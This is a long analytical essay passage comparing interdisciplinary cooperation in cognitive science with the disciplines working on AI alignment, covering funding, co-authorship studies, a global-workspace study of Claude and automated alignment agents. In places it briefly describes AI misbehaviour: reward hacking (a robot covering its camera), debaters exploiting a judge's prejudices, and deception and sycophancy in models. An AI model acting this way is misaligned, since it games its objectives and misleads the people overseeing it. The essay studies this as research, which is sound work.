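Núñez and colleagues explained the difference using two versions of cognitive science that Howard Gardner had described in *The Mind's New Science*. In the weak version, the disciplines cooperate but remain separate. In the strong version, they "blend together into one seamless cognitive science". In their view, the field had not progressed from the weak version to the strong one.

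This clarifies their position but does not answer Gentner, who understood the difference and thought the strong version was a bad goal. Their evidence about the imbalance is harder for her to dismiss, because even the weak version requires disciplines to cooperate, and nearly all anthropologists have left the field. A critic could therefore stop demanding a common theory and still conclude that cognitive science is not doing well at the weaker aim.

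Gardner's two versions also leave a large gap. Rosenbloom and Forbus place cognitive science there, because it has its own identity and trains people to work across disciplines but has not taken over those disciplines. Philosophers and historians have described several ways two fields can be connected without merging.

### Theories that connect two fields

Lindley Darden and Nancy Maull described one of these ways in *Interfield Theories* (1977). An interfield theory explains how the things studied in one field relate to those studied in another. Around 1900, geneticists were crossing plants and inferring units of heredity from the proportions of different offspring, while cytologists were observing chromosomes under microscopes. According to the chromosome theory, the units of heredity, later called genes, are located on the chromosomes. Geneticists could then predict that genes on the same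 chromosome would tend to be inherited together, and cytologists had an explanation of what chromosomes do. The two fields remained separate and kept their own methods.

The experiments of the 1960s on Chomsky's transformations relied on a similar connection. Psychologists assumed that each transformation in a sentence's derivation corresponds to one step in the listener's mind. The time needed to understand a sentence should then be

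a + bn

where *n* is the number of transformations, *b* is the time each one takes, and *a* is the time for everything else. In the grammars of the period, "The man ate the food" needs no optional transformations, while "Wasn't the food eaten by the man?" needs three, one each for the passive, the negative and the question. If each took 0.2 seconds, the question should take 0.6 seconds longer than the plain statement.

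This formula let psychologists measure consequences of a linguist's description. When it failed, linguists could keep the grammar and give up only the assumed link to mental steps. After a link between two fields fails, each may go back to its own work with its theory intact. The chromosome theory held two fields together because its predictions kept succeeding.

In 1968 the philosopher Jerry Fodor, the psychologist Merrill Garrett and the linguist Thomas Bever made a more limited connection. They noticed that some verbs allow more kinds of sentence structure than others. "Know" can take an object, as in "knew the man", or a whole clause, as in "knew that the man had left", while "meet" takes only an object. If listeners use a verb to work out a sentence's structure, a verb that allows more structures should make the sentence harder to understand. "The box the man the child knew carried was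 empty" should therefore be harder than the same sentence with "met".

They tested such sentences by asking people to paraphrase them and to put scrambled words back in order, and the results supported the hypothesis. Coltheart uses this paper to argue that the work must be multidisciplinary but the people doing it need not be. None of the three researchers was notably expert outside his own discipline. One was a philosopher, but the paper drew only on linguistics and psychology, so on this view counting the researchers' disciplines would overstate the range of the research by one.

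### Trading zones

Two groups may also work together without a theory that connects their fields. The historian Peter Galison studied how theorists, experimenters and instrument makers in twentieth-century physics cooperated although they often understood the same thing differently. He compared them to peoples who trade without sharing a language or agreeing on what the goods are worth. They need to agree only on the exchange itself, and may use a pidgin, a simplified mixture of their languages, to conduct it. If later generations grow up speaking the pidgin, it can become a creole, a full language. Galison called the places where such exchange happens "trading zones", and Paul Thagard applied the idea to cognitive science in *Being interdisciplinary* (2005).

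The verb experiment could have taken place in a trading zone. A linguist sorts verbs by the structures they allow, and a psychologist measures which sentences people find hard. They must agree that "know" allows a clause and "meet" does not, but they can disagree about whether a grammar describes anything in the mind, the question that later divided their disciplines.

A trading zone therefore requires less of the fields involved than an interfield theory does, and it leaves them with less obligation to each other. Trade stops when one side no longer wants what the other offers, and it can be one-sided from the start. Psychologists used Chomsky's grammars in their experiments, but his followers had little use for the results if they thought a grammar should be judged on sentences alone.

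Rosenbloom and Forbus use the same comparison with languages. They say cognitive scientists write in a pidgin made up of terms from several disciplines, and that younger researchers are turning it into a creole. This is their impression from observing graduate students and young researchers. Most creoles get most of their vocabulary from one language, usually that of the more powerful group, so young cognitive scientists might all become fluent in a shared language that consists mostly of psychology. Rosenbloom and Forbus do not discuss this risk.

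### What theories and problems can each do

A shared theory gives people a reason to use results from outside their own discipline. A geneticist who accepted the chromosome theory could learn about heredity from a photograph of a cell, even if she had never prepared a cell herself. Teachers can also use a shared theory to decide what students must know, and reviewers can use it to help judge unfamiliar work. Cognitive scientists had some of these advantages when most of them wrote their theories as explicit rules.

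The disadvantage of defining a field by a theory is that people who reject the theory have to leave or argue about the field's foundations. If cognitive science had required everyone in 1980 to accept that the mind uses symbolic rules, Rumelhart and McClelland would have had to publish their network outside the field. A field defined by a theory is also in trouble if the theory turns out to be wrong.

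A shared problem can survive such mistakes, and people with very different theories can work on it, but they need not read one another. A linguist and a psychologist could both spend their careers on how people understand sentences, the linguist writing grammars and the psychologist measuring reading times, and each could regard the other's work as irrelevant. Milkowski and Hohol (2021), in *Explanations in Cognitive Science*, suggest that collaboration may follow from the nature of cognitive phenomena, if explaining them requires several perspectives. They add that this need not produce a unified discipline, and that cognitive scientists differ over whether to seek one. If their suggestion is right, a problem holds a field together for as long as people cannot solve it alone, and researchers discover topic by topic whether they can.

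### When the problem belongs to one discipline

The choice of problem also affects which discipline dominates a field. Rosenbloom and Forbus traced psychology's dominance of cognitive science to their shared goal of understanding the mind. AI researchers, linguists and anthropologists study the mind only some of the time. For example, a computer scientist can succeed in AI by building a better translation program without learning anything about people, whereas a psychologist who learns how people translate has contributed to the shared goal.

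Coltheart accepts this reasoning and approves of the result. He defines cognitive science as the multidisciplinary study of mental processes and argues that work must involve cognitive psychology to count. Suppose AI researchers use linguistics to build a program that predicts the next word on a phone. They have combined two of the six disciplines, but they need not have learned anything about how human readers predict words. Coltheart concludes that cognitive psychology is missing, and he proposes replacing the hexagon of six equal disciplines with a wheel that has psychology at its hub. Only five of the fifteen possible pairs of disciplines include psychology, so the other ten would no longer count as cognitive science unless psychology joined them.

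His reading of the 2021 volume seems to support him. He judged that every paper drew on cognitive psychology. Of the 77 multidisciplinary papers, 38 drew on linguistics, 26 on AI, 18 on philosophy, eight on cognitive neuroscience and six on anthropology. He counts three papers as drawing on one discipline and describes them as purely about linguistics or AI, which is hard to reconcile with his judgment that they also drew on psychology, but this hardly changes the totals. A bigger problem is that the journal's editors choose papers about the mind, and most of its authors are psychologists. Their papers would probably cite psychology even if the mind could be studied without it.

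The phone example also shows less than Coltheart thinks. The program falls outside cognitive science because its designers were not asking about the mind, and one can ask about the mind without using findings from psychology. Chomsky's proof that no finite-state machine can produce English, for example, combined linguistics with the mathematics of machines, and it persuaded Miller that a whole class of theories about speakers had to be wrong. Coltheart could reply that the proof was only about language until someone like Miller applied it to people, but then psychologists would decide when another discipline's work becomes relevant, which is what Gentner and others object to.

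Coltheart's imagined collaborations are similar. In one, a psychologist wonders how readers tell apart words with the same letters, such as "now", "won" and "own". He hears of a machine learning technique for distinguishing items that differ only in the order of their parts, and calls an AI researcher. Coltheart says the AI researcher could also be the one to call, but in all five of his examples the psychologist already has the question. Such calls are useful to psychologists, but an AI researcher who only answers them has less reason to come to the conference than one whose own questions are on the programme.

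Rosenbloom and Forbus instead propose studying intelligence of every kind, which would change the problem and make AI as central as psychology. This would give more disciplines a reason to join, but would also make it easier for them to work separately. A biologist studying crows and an engineer testing a robot may both be studying intelligence, but they are less likely to need each other's results than two people trying to explain why a child says *goed*.

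How much researchers need one another also depends on their theories. According to one influential recent theory, the brain constantly predicts sensory input and uses the errors to improve its predictions. A psychologist who adopts this theory has to learn some statistics and has good reason to ask neuroscientists whether brain cells signal such errors. Psychology absorbed much of its interest in computational models from cognitive science, so work that now looks purely psychological may owe much to earlier cooperation. For this reason, Gentner calls psychology a major beneficiary.

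Some researchers in a department can therefore depend on another discipline while their colleagues do not. A psychologist who wants to know whether children can extend a verb ending to a new word has to learn from linguistics which endings the language allows. A psychologist who measures how quickly people forget a list of digits can do much of her work without consulting another discipline, even if she belongs to the same society and would describe her problem in the same words.

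## Which disciplines work on AI alignment, 2016 to 2026

Alignment depends on knowing what people intend, which psychologists, philosophers and social scientists already study. It is harder to establish how much they contribute to alignment research.

Some of the field's first ideas came from outside computer science. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces research on AI safety to Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who warned that an AI system much more intelligent than people could be catastrophic. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* set out five problems that machine learning researchers could work on. One is reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward without doing what its designers wanted. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no dirt might cover its camera. Another is scalable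 oversight, or how people can supervise a system when they cannot check all its work. Most studies of the literature use the label "AI safety", which is wider than alignment because it also covers the misuse of AI.

### The case for social scientists

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, is the best-known appeal to other disciplines. It starts from a simple plan. Researchers ask people many questions about which actions are better, train a model on the answers, and then train the AI system to take actions the model rates highly. How well this works depends on how well people answer, but people have biases and limited time, and they lack the knowledge to answer some questions. Deciding whether an injury was medical malpractice, for instance, may take an expert in medicine and another in law.

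One proposed remedy is debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person reads the exchange and picks the winner. In Irving and Askell's example, someone asks where to go on holiday. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The system arguing for Alaska objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the other replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow the argument, without having to think of the passport problem or its solution. Irving and Askell hoped that the best way to win would be to give true and useful answers, but a system might also win by exploiting the judge's prejudices.

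Irving and Askell suspected that debate would have a threshold, improving the decisions of good judges and making those of bad judges worse. Suppose, for example, that whoever wins most of five independent points wins the debate. A judge who is right about each point 60 per cent of the time will choose the right winner in 68 per cent of debates, while one who is right 40 per cent of the time will do so in 32 per cent. The points in a real debate affect one another, and they offered the threshold only as an intuition, but it explains why they wanted to study the judges.

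The AI systems of 2019 could not yet debate such questions well, so Irving and Askell proposed experiments in which people played the systems' part. An experimenter might ask two physicists to argue for different answers to a physics problem in front of a judge who knows no physics, and count how often the right answer wins. No one involved would need to know machine learning, but the experimenter would need to know how to design an experiment and how people reason. Irving and Askell thought most safety researchers lacked this background, and they invited psychologists, cognitive scientists, economists and political scientists, among others, to join the work. However, they discussed alignment with only one person's values, because they considered that hard enough, and so set aside many of the questions a political scientist would ask.

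In OpenAI's announcement of the paper, Irving and Askell said that the company was starting this research and hiring full-time social scientists. Language models can now argue in ordinary English, so researchers have less need for people to stand in for them, but someone still has to study the judges. Few papers at the main AI conferences report studies of people. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) found them in 1.1 per cent of the 2,182 safety papers at ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, or about 24 papers across all safety topics. The figure is probably too low for the field as a whole, because it comes from titles and abstracts and leaves out journals, where psychologists publish most of their work. Still, it suggests that the 2019 appeal did little to change what safety researchers present at conferences.

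### What the papers are about

Three recent studies describe the topics, methods and co-authorships of AI safety research, but none reports the authors' disciplines. They therefore don't show what share of the papers philosophers write, a figure that researchers have had for cognitive science since 1998.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers found by November 2023. They recorded the authors' affiliations but analysed the papers by topic. They wanted to test the common view that AI safety is mainly about threats to human survival, and found that most of the papers dealt with more immediate problems. The largest group was on noise and outliers, such as how to train a program when some examples have the wrong label. Others were on attacks that fool a program with altered inputs, or on robots and simulated agents that must learn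 without doing anything dangerous, and some were purely philosophical.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that AI safety continues the older engineering tradition of making aircraft and medicines safe, and that the field should welcome people with different motives. The variety they found comes partly from their search terms, which included "robust" as well as "safe" and "align". Much ordinary machine learning work is about robustness, whether or not its authors think of themselves as safety researchers. The variety is also mostly within engineering. For example, a statistician and a computer scientist could have written many of the papers on noisy data together.

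Silva and Oduro defined safety much more narrowly, as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. They had a language model classify 69,290 papers by their titles and abstracts. Safety grew from 34 papers in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of each year's papers, and overtook AI ethics, which studies harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Three topics made up 72 per cent of the safety papers: interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training. Only 21 papers were mainly about policy and governance.

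The two fields also relied on different evidence. A paper can appear in more than one row of this table.

| Method or evidence | Safety papers (%) | Ethics papers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8 | 68.5 |
| Analysis of a model's internal workings | 37.6 | 2.2 |
| Attacks on models | 21.4 | 3.5 |
| Studies of people | 1.1 | 10.5 |
| Systems already in use | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Audits | 0.4 | 4.9 |

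This is the best available evidence that alignment research draws little on the methods of social science. A second language model's decisions about which papers to keep matched the first's 98 per cent of the time, though their judgements of how central safety or ethics was to a paper matched less closely.

Silva and Oduro mainly argue that safety researchers overlook harm to Black people. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named a Black community. This result is partly due to their definition, which usually assigns social bias to ethics rather than safety. They therefore also looked at the papers' wording, whatever their field. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only three described the harm as a matter of safety.

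They also report that 97.1 per cent of safety papers appeared at conferences on machine learning or language processing, and the other 2.9 per cent at the three ethics conferences. The ethics conferences are small and published only 2.5 per cent of all the papers in the sample, so safety researchers were not avoiding them.

### Safety and ethics researchers

Roytburg and Miller studied who writes papers together. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, selected 6,442 on safety or ethics, and used keywords to classify each as safety, ethics or mixed. They then mapped the collaborations of the 4,564 authors who wrote at least two of these papers. They report that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between people on the same side. Safety researchers worked with one another in 73.5 per cent of their collaborations, and ethics researchers in 68.2 per cent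 of theirs.

These percentages fit together if, out of every 100 collaborations, 47 join two safety researchers, 36 join two ethics researchers and 17 join one of each. If people had chosen their co-authors at random, about 49 of the 100 would have crossed between the sides, so there is a real separation. But this breakdown omits people who had worked on both safety and ethics. The calculation apparently either leaves them out or assigns each of them to one side. By the study's own keywords, they made up 51 per cent of the regular authors in the network, which makes the divide look much less severe than the 83 per cent figure does.

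Roytburg and Miller also warn that the links between the two sides depend on a few people. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest routes between safety and ethics researchers. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 per cent, so nearly all of this concentration comes from the general shape of the network. A better sign of separation is that chains of up to five collaborations connect 16.9 per cent of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, against 21.5 per cent with random labels.

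The study did not measure citations, so safety researchers may read work on ethics without writing any of it. The divide is also not necessarily between disciplines, since a computer scientist who looks for bias in a hiring program and one who tests a chatbot's defences may have had the same training.

### Paying other disciplines to take part

The largest current effort described here is the Alignment Project, a fund led by the British government's AI Security Institute. The institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) put the fund at over £15 million. The fund then grew, and in the first round the institute and its partners awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, an average of roughly £450,000 each. The partners include Amazon Web Services, the Canadian AI Safety Institute and Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models.

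The UK government's grant listing, *The Alignment Project*, invites researchers in fields from computer science to cognitive science and offers grants, mostly of between £50,000 and £1 million. Applicants can also request computing time, which a philosophy or psychology department could rarely afford. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reports that over 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and that the winning projects include work in mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science.

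A list of fields does not show how the money was divided, and a single project would be enough to put cognitive science on it. The funding conditions concern the problem a project addresses. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* sets out two goals, which are to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions and to design systems that do not attempt them. An economist can qualify by applying the theory of incentives to AI systems, without working with a computer scientist. The four advisers the UK government named at the launch, Yoshua Bengio, Zico Kolter, Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, are all computer scientists. The first grants date from early 2026, so it is too soon to judge the research.

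The UK AI Security Institute also has a smaller scheme, *Strengthening AI Resilience*, for which social scientists are a more obvious fit. The institute announced 20 grants of up to £200,000 for protecting systems such as hospitals, transport and financial markets from risks that AI creates. Someone who studies how hospitals respond to equipment failures has relevant expertise. But these projects are mainly about how society copes with AI, so they add little to alignment research.

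### A theory of consciousness in a language model

Researchers can also use another discipline's ideas without hiring anyone from it. In July 2026 a team at Anthropic tested whether a language model has something like a global workspace, a concept from the study of consciousness. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988. According to his theory, the brain contains many specialised processors, such as those that recognise faces or keep the body upright, which work at the same time and mostly in isolation. A person becomes conscious of information when it enters a shared workspace that all the processors can read, so someone who notices a face can describe it, remember it or decide to walk away from it.

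The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux later developed a version based on nerve cells with long connections across the brain. It predicts that a stimulus enters the workspace suddenly. A faint image causes a little activity that dies away, but an image just strong enough to notice sets off widespread activity, which they call ignition, about a quarter of a second later. The workspace has a small capacity, so attending to one thing can delay or prevent awareness of another.

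In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for representations with five properties of conscious information. The model should be able to report them, call them up on request, reason with them and use them for many different tasks, and they should be only a small part of what it represents. The researchers took no position on whether the model has experiences.

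They began with what the model can report. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and its state at each layer is a long list of numbers. Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change in this state affects the words the model produces, then or later. In any single text the effect may depend on the subject, so they averaged it over 1,000 texts. For layer ℓ, they calculated

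J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(ℓ)

where h(ℓ) is the state at that layer and h(final) is the state at the last one. Multiplying a state by J(ℓ) and applying the model's usual last step gives a ranked list of words that the state tends to make the model say. Suppose that in three texts a change raises the score of "spider" by 2, 3 and 1, and changes the score of "Tuesday" by 6, −3 and −3. The averages are 2 and 0, so the method connects the change with "spider". The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens, and they call the states that combine a few such word-related patterns the J-space.

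The researchers chose these representations for being reportable, so that property was not a discovery, but the other four could have been absent. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary by Dehaene and Naccache (2026), describes several of the experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers asked the model to work out 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence, the J-space contained 9 and then 7, though neither number appeared in the sentence. In another test, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then said that the passage was in French and gave the franc as the country's old currency, but it continued the passage in Spanish. Removing the strongest J-space representations likewise left most basic abilities intact but impaired flexible reasoning.

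These results are good evidence that the model uses some of its representations for deliberate tasks and others for routine ones, but weaker evidence for a workspace in the full sense. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the model has no clearly separate processors, and that information passes through its layers in one direction, whereas the brain sends signals in loops. They also acknowledge that other theories explain conscious access differently, and their five properties do not decide between those theories. Hugging Face's article *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the work does not settle whether Claude has subjective experiences.

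### How deep the borrowing went

The theory shaped the experiments as well as the name. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* says that the neuroscientists' model "inspired much of our work". Researchers on consciousness have long used verbal report to tell which information is conscious, and the Anthropic team used it to choose which representations to study. The team then based its tests on the five properties.

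Dehaene and Naccache also influenced the research directly, by exchanging several rounds of comments with Jack Lindsey, one of the paper's lead researchers, in May and June 2026, while his team was still working on it. In their first draft, they objected that nobody had shown ignition. In later analyses, the early layers represented both possibilities when the evidence was ambiguous, but the J-space quickly settled on one. They also objected that the J-space seemed to hold about 25 concepts, while human working memory holds three or four items. The team then found that many of these concepts were different words for the same thing, and that the J-space held about six coherent ideas. Dehaene and Naccache still regard the evidence on ignition and capacity as incomplete. As the theory's developers, they have a reason to welcome a result that extends it, but their objections led to new tests.

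The theory contributed to alignment too. If the model reasons silently with the same representations it uses to speak, training it to say certain things should change how it thinks even when it says nothing. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The training improved its behaviour when nobody interrupted it, and removing the new representations largely reversed the improvement. In this case the theory suggested the experiments, though an engineer who had never heard of Baars could have made the same prediction from them.

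The technical work nevertheless came from machine learning. The Jacobian lens refines an earlier tool for reading a model's layers, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* had only Anthropic authors, according to Liang's (2026) slides on the paper. The neuroscientists joined late as commentators, which was a smaller commitment than helping to plan the first experiments of a joint project.

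It is less clear what neuroscience gained. Dehaene and Naccache call the finding a "landmark in consciousness research" because it offers a version of their theory that researchers can take apart and test. But if Claude had shown no sign of ignition, that would not have counted against their account of the brain, because they could have concluded that Claude differs from people, as they do from its lack of loops. A result about the brain would require new recordings from people or animals. They suggest using such recordings to test whether nerve cells at the front of the brain store conscious and unconscious information in overlapping patterns, as Claude does, or whether some cells are reserved for the workspace, as their theory originally predicted.

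## Whether alignment risks the same partial integration

Dehaene and Naccache contributed to Anthropic's study as outside commentators, and alignment researchers may go on using other disciplines in this occasional way. The history of cognitive science suggests an argument for expecting it:

- A field whose members share a problem but no theory drifts toward its largest discipline.
- Alignment is a field of this kind, and its largest discipline is machine learning.
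- Alignment will therefore drift toward machine learning.

This argument is an inference from the two histories, not a finding from research that compares them. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) also compares AI research with the history of psychology, but its comparison is about how to explain a model rather than who does the research. It likens researchers who study only a model's behaviour to behaviourists, and presents interpretability as a challenge to them.

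### Whether the premises hold

Cognitive science is weaker evidence for the claim about drift than it seems. According to Núñez and colleagues, psychology took over the field, but it was not the largest discipline in the journal's first volume. It became dominant partly because it offered far more jobs and already studied the human mind. The lack of a theory may have mattered less, since AI researchers were already moving away from the field in the 1980s, when most cognitive scientists still accepted the computational theory.

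A better premise would be that a field drifts toward the discipline that offers the most jobs and whose ordinary work already counts as progress on the shared problem. One case can't establish even that premise, and Rosenbloom and Forbus think the drift in that case was incomplete.

The revised premise fits alignment well. Someone who trains a model to lie less often is doing both machine learning and alignment research, but a political scientist who studies voting has to do much more work before anyone can use the results in training.

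Alignment also seems to lack a shared theory. *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short explanation of how alignment researchers use Kuhn's term, applies it to a field that broadly agrees on its problems but not on its concepts, theories or methods. The essay *The Field of AI Alignment* calls the hope that the field would acquire a paradigm "basically dead". *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* argues that interpretability already has small paradigms. Both essays could be right, because a specialty can agree on methods when the wider field does not.

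It is less certain that everyone shares a problem. According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control, while ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) considers defining AI safety as any research that aims to reduce harm from AI, but presents evidence that people in the field often speak and act as if it were narrower. A study of discrimination by a hiring program fits that definition, but safety researchers may regard it as someone else's subject.

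"Drift" is the weakest part of the argument, because alignment started close to machine learning and is more likely to stay mostly within it. *Bridging Today and the Future of Humanity* (2024) says that computer scientists already do most alignment work. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found safety researchers slightly less familiar with machine learning concepts than the other respondents, but only about ten respondents (9 per cent) were safety researchers.

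### What keeps other disciplines out

The best evidence on what might keep it there comes from *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them about research that collects data directly from people, such as experiments, surveys and fieldwork. Respondents rated how much various barriers had affected their own use of such research, from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact).

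| Barrier | Technical researchers | All respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of time | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Lack of funding | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Lack of participants | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Uncertainty about methods | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Lack of collaborators | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Effect on publication | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Effect on career | 0.8 | 0.9 |

In cognitive science, modellers complained that reviewers demanded experiments on people. In alignment, respondents put publication near the bottom of their list of obstacles, which suggests that reviewers demanding benchmark scores are not the main deterrent to human studies. Cost matters more. One interviewee had to abandon a $300,000 study of how people interact with AI after losing a grant, while another estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. Researchers who can publish several computational papers in the time one human study takes also have reason to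 avoid human studies, even without hostile reviewers.

Technical and sociotechnical researchers also differ in how useful they consider studies of people. Respondents rated the usefulness of these studies and other methods for four risks. Bo and colleagues estimate that sociotechnical researchers, who study AI together with the people and institutions around it, rated studies of people 0.74 points higher than other methods for a serious risk that already exists, such as biased decisions. The gap was 0.32 points smaller among technical researchers and 0.33 points smaller for future risks. If these effects simply add up, the gap for a risk like human extinction is 0.41 points among sociotechnical researchers and only 0.09 among technical ones. Most respondents came through a conference that attracts several disciplines, so technical researchers in general may favor studies of people even less.

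Training can pass these preferences on. Several junior researchers said their supervisors or institutions discouraged studies of people. One doctoral student with a technical adviser planned to "shoehorn in the things that I think are important" while keeping the thesis looking like AI research. Bo and colleagues think existing safety fellowships are narrow in the same way and propose adding tracks for research on people. This evidence comes from researchers' accounts of their experience, which is weaker than a count of what jobs and fellowships require. Technical researchers also reported collaborating across disciplines less than any other group, and they have the least need to if most of their potential collaborators already share their methods.

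Alignment funding has not yet run as long as Sloan's had when it stopped, so nobody can yet say whether it will lapse in the same way. Bo and colleagues object that the Alignment Project and an earlier OpenAI programme mainly targeted technical work, which discourages researchers from writing other proposals. This criticism is somewhat harsh on the Alignment Project, which is open to other disciplines and whose average grant would have paid for the abandoned study. An interviewee who reviews grant applications saw promising movement toward funding sociotechnical research.

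Successful subfields could also leave alignment, as AI left cognitive science. Interpretability is the obvious candidate. Its papers already appear mostly at machine learning conferences, and *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* accepts that one can view interpretability as a subfield of machine learning. If interpretability researchers stopped thinking of themselves as working on alignment, the remaining field would look more diverse because it would have a smaller share of engineers, but it would have lost the people best able to examine what happens inside a model.

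### Where alignment differs

A company that trains a model to stop flattering its users can find out fairly soon whether the training worked, whereas psychologists can disagree for a century about why people forget without any product failing. Quick feedback should help other disciplines, because an engineer who doubts a psychologist's idea can try it.

Such tests work less well for the most dangerous failures. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody can safely put a very capable AI in a position to do serious harm and see what it does. Researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much these reveal. Bowkis and colleagues contrast physics, where repeated testing corrects mistakes well, with psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify and repeated testing works less well. Alignment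 resembles engineering when a failure is common and easy to reverse, but for the worst failures, hypotheses are hard to verify, as in psychology, and there is less room for error.

Companies do much of the alignment research, which removes some of the pressures that sent cognitive scientists back to psychology. A company can hire an anthropologist for a project without asking whether an anthropology journal would publish the results. But the company also chooses the questions. Bo and colleagues say that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI until very recently focused more on what models can do than on how people use them. Their interviewees said that companies and non-profit organisations often lack the ethics boards through which universities approve research on people. One non-profit works around this by paying for student fellowships at universities.

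Time pressure favours machine learning over the other disciplines. A university can spend ten years training students in several disciplines, but the models they started with will be long out of date by the time they finish. Even a single study may take too long, and one interviewee said that researchers cannot always test models on people when the models are updated frequently. Results that do not depend on a particular model, such as findings about which bad arguments persuade human judges, would stay useful for longer.

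It may also be right for engineers to predominate. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argues that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiment and intuition, with little help from sophisticated theory, and expects the same of alignment. *The Field of AI Alignment* uses the joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight, where he can see, though he dropped them in the park, to suggest that researchers choose problems on which they can make visible progress instead of the ones that matter most. Neither essay settles how hard the remaining problems are. But if the optimistic view is right, a field made up mostly of engineers could succeed, so their share of the authors does not by itself show that alignment has gone wrong. To judge that, one has to ask whether alignment depends on questions that engineers cannot answer alone.

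### What automated research changes

AI systems are beginning to do some of the engineers' work. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues say that a shortage of human researchers is holding back progress in alignment, and they built AI agents that outperformed people on one research problem. In a larger study that followed in August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 could correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. These included deception, compliance with disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy, which the paper defines as giving in to a user's belief instead of holding to the truth.

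Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored the model on three to five benchmarks. The agents could not see the test questions or train on a stronger model's answers. A method also failed if it clearly worsened the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

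The score on a benchmark is the share of the gap to a perfect result that the training closes:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

If training raises a model's score from 0.6 to 0.9 out of 1, it closes 0.3 of a gap of 0.4, or 75 per cent. Chen and colleagues combined these percentages across benchmarks with a geometric mean, which gives a lower result when they are uneven. Closing 80 per cent of the gap on one benchmark and 20 per cent on another gives √(0.8 × 0.2), or 40 per cent. If training closes none of the gap on even one benchmark, the overall result is zero.

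For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. Selected methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, and could spend up to eight hours on each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception, and the human researchers 20 per cent.

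Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not revise the ideas they submitted. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it includes some luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the general-abilities check, and a second attempt might have made a great difference there.

In another test, agents did about as well in 30 runs that started from a human idea as in 30 where they chose their own direction. Chen and colleagues suggest that today's agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. But all the human researchers were technical specialists, and the agents worked toward the same benchmarks in every run. The test therefore didn't measure what a psychologist might add by asking whether a benchmark for deception measures deception. Chen and colleagues propose a division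 of labour in which people still choose or build the benchmarks, and they warn that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to check. The version on Anthropic's blog drops the words "well-characterized" and has the broader title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

Automation could therefore make other disciplines more important. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid people $150 an hour. When improving a score is this cheap, choosing the right score becomes a larger part of the work. But cheap agents could also produce so much benchmark research that hardly anyone attends to other kinds. The agents also tend to follow the existing literature. In the sycophancy experiments, 98 per cent of the methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, which builds on an approach already prominent in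 that literature.

Bowkis and colleagues also warn that agents with the same training may make the same mistakes. Suppose that two safety tests each miss one dangerous model in ten. If their errors are independent, only one dangerous model in 100 passes both. If both tests miss the same models because they rest on the same false assumption, one in ten passes both. Researchers from different disciplines are less likely to share all their assumptions, which is a practical reason to involve several disciplines in judging the evidence.

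### Whose judgements should train a model

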